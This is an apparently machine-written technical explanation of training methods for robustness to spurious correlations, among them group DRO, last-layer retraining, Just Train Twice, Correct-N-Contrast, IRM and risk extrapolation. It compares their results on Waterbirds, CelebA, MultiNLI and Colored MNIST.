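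Training for the worst group still worked fairly well on CelebA when the group labels were imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

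### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

The backgrounds in Waterbirds are scenes of ocean, lake or forest. In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy reliably. A plain average over these sets would not reflect the training distribution, so the researchers compute average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

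CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, with the labels "blond" and "not blond". In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. A pair counts as containing a negation if the second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the size of every group:

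| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| | Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| | Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 |
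| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 |

The spurious correlation takes a different form in each dataset. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label with 95% accuracy. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which is right for 85% of the training images. The correlation does harm by making the network less likely to classify a man as blond. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one.

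### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, on the third. Both had already learned from other data, the ResNet from the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The researchers compared ERM and group DRO under three kinds of regularisation, meaning restrictions that limit how closely a model can fit its training data:

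- Standard regularisation, with training until the network fits nearly every example. For the image networks this includes an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda=0.0001$.
- A strong L2 penalty, with $\lambda=1$ on Waterbirds and $\lambda=0.1$ on CelebA.
- Early stopping, after one pass through the images or three through the sentences.

Each cell gives training accuracy, then test accuracy, in per cent:

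| Regularisation | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.3 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 97.6 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
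| Strong L2 | CelebA | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 86.2 / 93.8 | 80.1 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 91.3 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 91.5 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both objectives gave 41.1% accuracy in CelebA's worst group because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. Average loss is the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the data, so no group's loss can exceed the average divided by its share. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA. If the average training loss is 0.0001, their loss is at most 0.012, and minimising the highest group loss can gain almost nothing.

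Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO scored 76.9% there without extra regularisation, against 60.0% for ERM, although both networks fitted the training set perfectly. Group DRO emphasises conflicting examples from the start, so it may arrive at a different one of the many models that fit the data.

A strong penalty prevents a perfect fit, so the network has to make some errors on the training data. ERM makes them in the small groups, because errors there add little to the average loss. Its training accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Group DRO kept that accuracy at 97.5% and 93.4%, and most of it carried over to new images. Early stopping had a similar effect. A strong penalty did not help BERT, so on MultiNLI only early stopping made a difference.

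Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also found that group DRO depends on early stopping. Its worst-group accuracy was about 68% on Waterbirds and 66% on CelebA when training ran to the end, and about 91% on both when they kept the network from the best point in training.

### Comparing group DRO with a well-tuned ERM model

Comparing the two objectives under a strong penalty exaggerates the advantage of group DRO. The penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, which accounts for part of the 63-point gap to group DRO's 84.6%. If we compare the best row in the table for each objective, group DRO beats ERM by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. When Sagawa and colleagues also searched over penalties and stopping times for both objectives, the gaps were 28, 41 and 11 points.

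Tuning ERM's settings can narrow the gap much further. Kirichenko and colleagues quote results from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, whose tuned ERM models reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Group DRO scored 87.1% and 86.9%, only about 2 and 7 points higher, and the Waterbirds figures varied by more than 2 points between runs. The tuning used worst-group accuracy on validation data, so it still required some group labels.

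ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on training settings unrelated to groups. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds in eight configurations that differed only in learning rate, penalty, batch size and whether images were randomly cropped and flipped. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, although average accuracy never fell below 94%. Anyone who reports a gain over ERM should therefore tune ERM as thoroughly as the method under test.

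### Adjusting for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, new examples are harder than training examples, and the difference is largest for small groups. In the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

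$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$, $n_g is their number, and $C$ is a constant that the engineer tunes. The square root reflects generalisation bounds such as Vapnik's. The extra terms change which group has the highest value in group DRO, whereas in ERM they would add up to a constant and have no effect.

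With $C=2$, the adjustment is 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore emphasizes the small group more than the large one until the small group's training loss is 0.23 lower. This value of $C$ gave the best validation result on Waterbirds. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$, results improved further on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

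On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Sagawa and colleagues explain that the penalty already controlled overfitting better there and that the gaps differed less between groups. CelebA's smallest group is also 25 times as large as the smallest in Waterbirds, so the same $C$ makes its adjustment only a fifth as large.

The adjustment does not replace regularisation. If the training loss is close to zero in every group, the adjustment puts nearly all the weight on the smallest group, which has very little loss left to reduce.

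### Balancing the groups and retraining the last layer

Since a worst-case solution resembles training on reweighted data, it is natural to try fixed weights first. There are several ways to do this:

- Equal sampling draws each group equally often, as group DRO does, but leaves out the changing weights $\beta_g$.
- Subsampling keeps the smallest group, cuts every other group to the same size at random, and applies ERM to what remains.
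- Last-layer retraining applies ERM to all the data, then replaces only the network's final layer with one fitted to balanced groups.

The table combines results from Sagawa and colleagues with those from Kirichenko and colleagues, who quote the subsampling figures from Idrissi and colleagues. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses where the source reports it.

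| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 66.4% (82.8%) |
| Equal sampling | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 64.8% (81.2%) |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Last layer retrained on training data | 90.2% (97.0%) | 80.7% (90.6%) | 71.5% (82.5%) |
| Last layer retrained on held-out data | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |

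Equal sampling came within six points of group DRO on the image data but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. There, it shows the model each entailment with a negation 44 times as often as each entailment without one. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO also samples groups equally, but it reduces a group's relative weight once that group's loss is low.

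How well equal weighting works also depends on when training stops. When Izmailov and colleagues weighted the loss by group size, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about 84% with early stopping and 49% without it. Giving examples extra weight, like copying them, leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged.

Subsampling does change it, because it removes aligned examples that the network could fit using the background. It also leaves most of the data unused. On Waterbirds it keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of 4,795, and on CelebA and MultiNLI it keeps about 3% and 4% of the training set. In Idrissi and colleagues' own comparison, subsampling still does as well as group DRO on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, it falls almost nine points short of the group DRO result in the table.

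Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, needs no group labels for the main training run. The final layer of a classifier is a linear rule applied to a list of numbers, or features, that the earlier layers compute from the input. For ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM and discard the final layer.
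2. Compute the features of held-out examples with known groups.
3. Draw an equal number of examples from each group and fit a new linear classifier with log loss. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of the weights to zero.
4. Repeat this with ten random draws and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, each draw contains about 530 images, far fewer than the number of features, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging three fitted classifiers also helped on CelebA, raising the score from about 85% for one classifier to 88.6%.

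The method nearly matches or exceeds group DRO on the two image datasets and is three points behind on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the spurious feature is whether they mention a demographic group, it scored 70.1% and group DRO scored 69.9%. Retraining takes minutes. Across the eight Waterbirds configurations, it scored between 88.0% and 93.1%, while ERM varied by 52 points.

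The comparison is somewhat unequal, because group DRO used the validation data only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining also fitted weights to that data. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining needed far fewer group labels, 1,199 compared with the 4,795 that group DRO needed for the training set alone. The MultiNLI validation set has more than 82,000 examples, so labelling all of it would be a large task.

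### What the network had already learned

Refitting a linear rule can succeed only if the features contain the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing every background with plain grey. An ERM network trained on the usual data scored 73.8% in the worst group of the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey images scored 95.5% on the grey test images. The ERM network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as it could have without the correlation, but its final layer also gave weight to the background.

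Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of ERM and group DRO networks on the same held-out data. On Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method for protecting small groups beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Group DRO's advantage thus came mostly from how the final layer weighted the features, and much less from better features.

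Much of the network's information about birds comes from pretraining on ImageNet, not from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, retrained its last layer on Waterbirds, and reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group. A network that started from random weights reached only 53.9% after the full procedure. The result was reversed on CelebA, which has 34 times as many images, with 73.1% from ImageNet features alone and 85.0% from random weights. The method therefore cannot be relied on to work on a small dataset without a suitable pretrained network.

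Another experiment made the invariant feature much harder to learn than the spurious one. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. The label depended on the vehicle, but in training the digit always agreed with the label. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Retraining the last layer raised this only to about 61%, roughly the level of a network trained on the digits alone, so the ERM network had learned almost nothing specific to vehicles. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the network's features did contain information about the vehicles, and retraining the last layer came close to the best attainable accuracy.

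Better features make higher worst-group accuracy possible. With ConvNeXt, a newer image network, Izmailov and colleagues used only ERM and last-layer retraining to reach a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. The gain over ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is larger than any difference between the better training methods above, so a comparison of methods is informative only if they all use the same pretrained network.

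### Penalties on the features

Some methods from 2025 try to shape the features during training instead of correcting the final layer later. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, start from group DRO and add two terms to its loss. They compute the average feature vector of each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water indicates a spurious direction, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background indicates a core direction. Averaging such differences over classes and backgrounds gives vectors $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The total loss is

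$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,a_{\text{spur}}\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|_\Sigma-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,a_{\text{core}}\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|_\Sigma,$$

where each $a$ measures how closely the final layer's weights align with a direction, and $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$ takes account of the features' covariance $\Sigma$. The added terms discourage the classifier from using the background and encourage it to use the bird.

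The motivation is a formula for the error in the worst group. Let $s$ and $c$ stand for the spurious and core products, without the constants $\lambda$. The error is $\Phi\big(\tfrac12(s-c)\big)$ in conflicting groups and $\Phi\big(\tfrac12(-s-c)\big)$ in aligned ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s=1$ and $c=3$, these errors are 15.9% and 2.3%. Reducing $s$ to zero makes both 6.7%, which helps the conflicting groups but hurts the aligned ones. However, the formula for alignment averages signed values over the classes, so two classes with weight vectors of equal size and opposite direction would cancel out even if the classifier relied strongly on the background.

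The new method's worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI, while Park and colleagues report 78.6%, 89.0% and 76.0% for group DRO. Most of the 12.6-point gain on Waterbirds probably reflects a weak baseline, because Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% there for group DRO, and Izmailov and colleagues 90.6%. On MultiNLI, the new result is slightly below the original group DRO figure of 77.7%.

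A test on Colored MNIST gives cleaner evidence because it removes only the added terms from the method. When colour and label agreed 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without either term, 71.6% with one and 72.8% with both. The benefit was greater with stronger correlations. At 99% agreement, the method scored 56.0% and group DRO scored 38.7%. When one group was missing from the training data, the method scored 59.6% and group DRO scored 44.1%.

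ElRep, another method from 2025, penalises the size of the final-layer features without distinguishing between directions. In the results Park and colleagues collected, it reached 88.8% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it scored 66.8%, the same as ERM, and its score varied by 5.2 points between runs. The results on these benchmarks are not a strong reason to replace a well-regularised group DRO model or last-layer retraining with either method, although the penalty on spurious directions looks useful when conflicting examples are extremely rare.

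### Signs of overfitting in a small group

During training, an engineer should plot training and validation accuracy for each group separately and record the weights $\beta_g$. A group needs a stronger penalty, earlier stopping or a larger $C$ if the gap between its two accuracies is wide, or if its validation accuracy rises and then falls while its training accuracy keeps rising. If a group's weight is low while its validation error is high, the network has probably memorised the group's training examples, and their low loss is keeping the weight low.

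On CelebA, retraining the last layer on training examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, against 88.3% with held-out examples. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute such differences to the earlier layers, which have already adapted to the rare training examples, so the features of those examples no longer resemble the features of new ones. A few rare examples can be more useful for retraining the last layer than for training the whole network. When the researchers left blond men out of the main training run and used them only to fit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

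All these checks need enough validation examples from the small group. With the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a two-point difference between two settings is weak evidence that one is better. Sagawa and colleagues could balance this set because they generated the images themselves. A validation set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and the standard error would be 8 points. If extra labelling is possible, collecting more validation examples from the small group is a sensible place to start, since the same examples can later be used to refit the last layer.

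## Training when groups are unlabelled or the reversal was never observed

Group DRO and last-layer retraining work only if somebody has labelled the examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. Sometimes the training data contain conflicting examples that nobody has labelled, as would be the case in Waterbirds if the 56 waterbirds on land were not marked. An ordinary model tends to misclassify such examples, so its errors can help identify them. In other cases, the data come from several environments, and the correlation varies in strength between them but never reverses, as in the training environments of Colored MNIST. The usual approach then is to look for a predictor that behaves the same way in every environment.

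### Just Train Twice

An ERM network that relies on the background will misclassify many birds on the wrong background. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these errors in place of group labels. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
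3. Build a new training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on the new set by ERM.

The limit on $T$ is essential, because a network that fits every training example leaves the error set empty.

Two earlier methods also do without group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, which it recomputes at every step. Learning from Failure trains two networks together and gives more weight to examples on which the first, deliberately biased network does badly. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses:

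| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

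JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, but only 48% on MultiNLI. The CivilComments result is weak evidence for JTT because, as Liu and colleagues note, balancing the two labels alone does about as well there as group DRO.

The error set is a cruder detector than these scores suggest. On Waterbirds it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. The reported rates imply that more than half of the set were waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every member of the set with a random example from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86%. JTT therefore seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups,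 and it matters little which images are picked from each group. On MultiNLI the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set and 1.0% of the training data, so JTT did little rebalancing, which may explain the smaller gain.

### Correct-N-Contrast

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use the first network's predictions to change what the second network learns to treat as similar. They first train a regularised ERM network and record its prediction for each training example. (Grouping the examples by clustering the network's features worked better than using its predicted labels.) The second network then learns from comparisons. Each one starts from an anchor, say a waterbird that the first network also called a waterbird, probably because it was on water. The method adds two kinds of example:

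- Positives have the anchor's label but a different prediction. Here they are waterbirds that the first network called landbirds, mostly on land.
- Negatives have a different label but the anchor's prediction. Here they are landbirds that the first network called waterbirds, mostly on water.

If $z$ is the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss for a positive $z^+$ is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z\cdot z_m^+/\tau}+\sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n^-/\tau}},$$

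where the sums run over all positives and negatives and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Lowering it moves the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives, which is hard to do with features that describe the background. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary log loss.

Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on Waterbirds, 88.8% on CelebA and 68.9% on CivilComments. This was nearly eight points above JTT on CelebA but slightly below it on CivilComments, where average accuracy also fell to 81.7%. Most of the gain comes from how the positives and negatives are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues chose them by label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as their ERM model's 62.6%.

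They also give a theoretical reason to bring the groups together. For each class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst group's loss exceeds the class average by at most

$$BC_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(m_y/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the largest average distance between the features of two groups in the class, $m_y$ is the number of groups in it, and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. The constants $B$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are upper limits on the final layer's weights, how fast the loss changes, and the loss itself. For the 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss, so the bound supports the idea but guarantees almost nothing for a group this small.

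### When the errors mislead

These methods assume that the first network follows the spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, a rule that follows colour is wrong on exactly the images whose colour conflicts with their label, and copying those about 5.7 times would remove the correlation between colour and label. If shape were instead right 90% of the time and colour 80%, the most accurate rule would follow shape, and its errors would be the images with flipped labels. Nine copies of each would make shape useless for predicting the label and leave colour as predictive as before, so JTT would replace a model that withstands the reversal with one that fails.

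Too few conflicting examples cause trouble as well. Zhang and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, in which colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images. They gave both methods the true colours in place of the first network's predictions, then replaced a share of them at random:

| Share replaced | JTT, worst group | Correct-N-Contrast, worst group |
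|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

Replacing even 1% creates more false conflicts than there are real ones. Correct-N-Contrast lost less accuracy at every level, but it still lost a lot. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example, there are no conflicting examples to find.

JTT also depends on timing. On Waterbirds it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set from the second network every 50 passes, but 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10. Frequent changes to the selected examples may be why CVaR DRO does poorly. On CelebA its changing selection covered only 13% of the worst group, while JTT's error set covered nearly 95%.

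Choosing these settings takes group labels on validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below an ERM model tuned for the worst group. They then tested smaller labelled sets:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
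| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A few hundred labels may be enough, since a tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images and a twentieth of the CelebA set is 993. The drop on Waterbirds comes at about 60 images. Roughly seven of those would be waterbirds on land, so a single error changes the measured accuracy on that group by 14 points.

A fully labelled validation set is better used to retrain a model's last layer than to choose settings for JTT. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with the same 1,199 labelled Waterbirds images and reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy. Their results were also seven points above JTT's on CelebA and two points above on MultiNLI. JTT makes more sense when there are enough labels to choose settings but too few to fit a classifier.

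### Errors between environments

Environment labels, such as the hospital or year in which data were collected, are often easier to get than group labels. Plain worst-case training over the environments fails if a spurious feature agrees with the label in all of them. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Predict then Interpolate*, instead use the environments to build better groups:

1. Train a separate classifier on each environment.
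2. Apply each classifier to every other environment, and split that environment's examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Run group DRO on all the resulting sets.

In their example, the invariant feature matches the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature always matches the label in the first environment and matches it 90% of the time in the second. A classifier trained on the first environment uses only the spurious feature, so in the second it is wrong on exactly the 10% of examples where that feature conflicts with the label. Weighting the correctly and incorrectly classified examples equally removes the spurious correlation, and worst-case training over the two sets produces a classifier that uses the invariant feature. The same reasoning applies to Colored MNIST, where the classifiers trained at agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.9 both rely on colour. Each therefore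 splits the other environment into aligned and conflicting images, and group DRO can use these sets as if they were labelled groups.

Bao and colleagues prove that the spurious correlation reverses among a classifier's errors when the classifier is trained in an environment with a stronger correlation and applied to one with a weaker correlation. The theorem assumes balanced labels, a spurious feature independent of the invariant one given the label, classifiers that have learned the exact probabilities, and predictions drawn at random from those probabilities. If the examples are instead split into correct and incorrect using the most likely label, the method has the same weakness as JTT. Where shape is the stronger cue, the errors are the examples with flipped labels, and training on the resulting groups discourages the final model from relying on shape.

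The method cannot work if a classifier gets every example in the other environment right. If it gets every example wrong, the correlation has already reversed between the two environments, and ordinary worst-case training is enough. Bao and colleagues report accuracy 23.85 points higher than invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on digits and product-style text reviews with added spurious features, and average worst-group accuracy 12.41 points higher than IRM on CelebA and ASK2ME, a text dataset.

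### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM does not look for conflicting examples. It uses the variation between environments to decide which features to trust. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns them into a prediction. They require one classifier to be optimal in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every environment } e \text{ and every classifier } w'.$$

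With squared or log loss, this means that the expected label given the features must be the same in every environment. The possible representations for Colored MNIST show what the constraint excludes:

| Features kept | Probability of the indicated label at $q=0.8$ | At $q=0.9$ | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.80 | 0.90 | No |
| Colour and shape, when they disagree (colour's label) | 0.57 | 0.75 | No |
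| Shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

Keeping no features also satisfies the constraint, but shape has the lower risk, so IRM selects shape.

The constraint is hard to use directly, because checking it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, and their regression example shows why they chose its form. In the example, $x_1$ is the cause, $x_2$ is the spurious feature, and $v$ is the variance of both the cause and the label noise. Let the representation be $(x_1,cx_2)$ and the classifier $(1,0)$, so $c=0$ is the invariant solution.

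The squared gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier is a much easier penalty to minimise than the more obvious choice, the squared distance between the classifier and the best classifier for each environment. Up to a constant, the squared gradient equals $c^2v^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ shrinks. The squared distance does not, because the best second weight is $v/((v+1)c)$, which grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. At $v=10$ the squared distance is about 83 for $c=0.1$ and jumps to 0 at $c=0$, so gradient descent cannot reach $c=0$.

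One loophole remains. Multiplying the representation by a small number and dividing the classifier by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ be the whole model:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative measures whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would lower its loss in that environment. On Colored MNIST, the ERM predictor is too confident at $q=0.8$, where the derivative of its log loss is 0.058, and not confident enough at $q=0.9$, where the derivative is $-0.058$. The two derivatives cancel over the pooled data. Their squares are tiny, so the shape predictor has a lower objective than the ERM predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 62.

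### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the environments' risks directly. The minimax version, MM-REx, maximises over combinations of environments with negative weights, whose effect on Colored MNIST was worked out above. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues also propose V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks and which they found simpler and more stable:

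$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R^e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)\big).$$

Colored MNIST shows why equal risks help. A fixed model's risk is a linear function of the agreement rate, so its risks in the two training environments determine its risk under reversal:

$$R(0.1)=R(0.8)+7\,\big[R(0.8)-R(0.9)\big].$$

The ERM predictor has log losses of 0.423 and 0.286 in training, and the formula gives a loss of about 1.38 under reversal. Every 0.01 of difference between the training losses adds 0.07 to the loss under reversal. If the training losses are equal, the reversal does not change the loss.

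Moving from the ERM predictor to the shape predictor equalises the risks at 0.562, but raises the lower one by 0.276 and the higher one by 0.139. The V-REx objective can improve under such a change. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, and differentiating the objective shows that raising the lower risk slightly, with the higher one held fixed, improves it whenever the gap exceeds $2/\beta$, which is 0.02 for $\beta=100$. Group DRO minimises only the higher risk, so making the better environment worse never improves its objective.

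### Results and tuning on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods with the same networks and settings:

| Method | Training accuracy | Accuracy under reversal |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% ± 0.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% ± 1.5 |
| ERM, grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

All three penalties recover most of what ERM loses, and the differences between them are small compared with the variation between runs. However, the figures are optimistic because some were tuned on the test set, as Krueger and colleagues note. V-REx and MM-REx were run with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, so it is safest to treat all three penalised scores as tuned this way.

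The same paper shows how such tuning can make a method look better than it is. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the held-out source, and V-REx's average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than ERM's. When they used the same settings on PACS, a similar collection, V-REx led by 0.5 points. In DomainBed, a benchmark that selects settings without using the test data, ERM, IRM and V-REx did about equally well.

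The timing of the penalty matters most. Krueger and colleagues had the best results on Colored MNIST when they increased the penalty's weight after about 100 passes. A strong penalty from the start drives the network towards a constant output, which has the same risk in every environment. If the weight increases too late, the network has already memorised the training images, so its loss is close to zero in every environment and both penalties vanish. Group DRO loses its effect for the same reason. Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen. This rule doesn't require test data, but they had tried it only on the dataset they derived it from.

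V-REx did better than IRM when the environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. At the strong imbalances where successes were counted, IRM did not beat chance with any of 340 random settings. V-REx beat chance in only 2.0% to 23.7% of the trials, so finding a good setting without test data would still be difficult.

### Too few environments

Two environments are enough on Colored MNIST because it has only one spurious feature. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments for a representation of rank $r$ and inputs with $d$ dimensions, which is at least 13 when $d=20$ and $r=10$. They call this requirement pessimistic because IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in simulations with 20 inputs and three environments.

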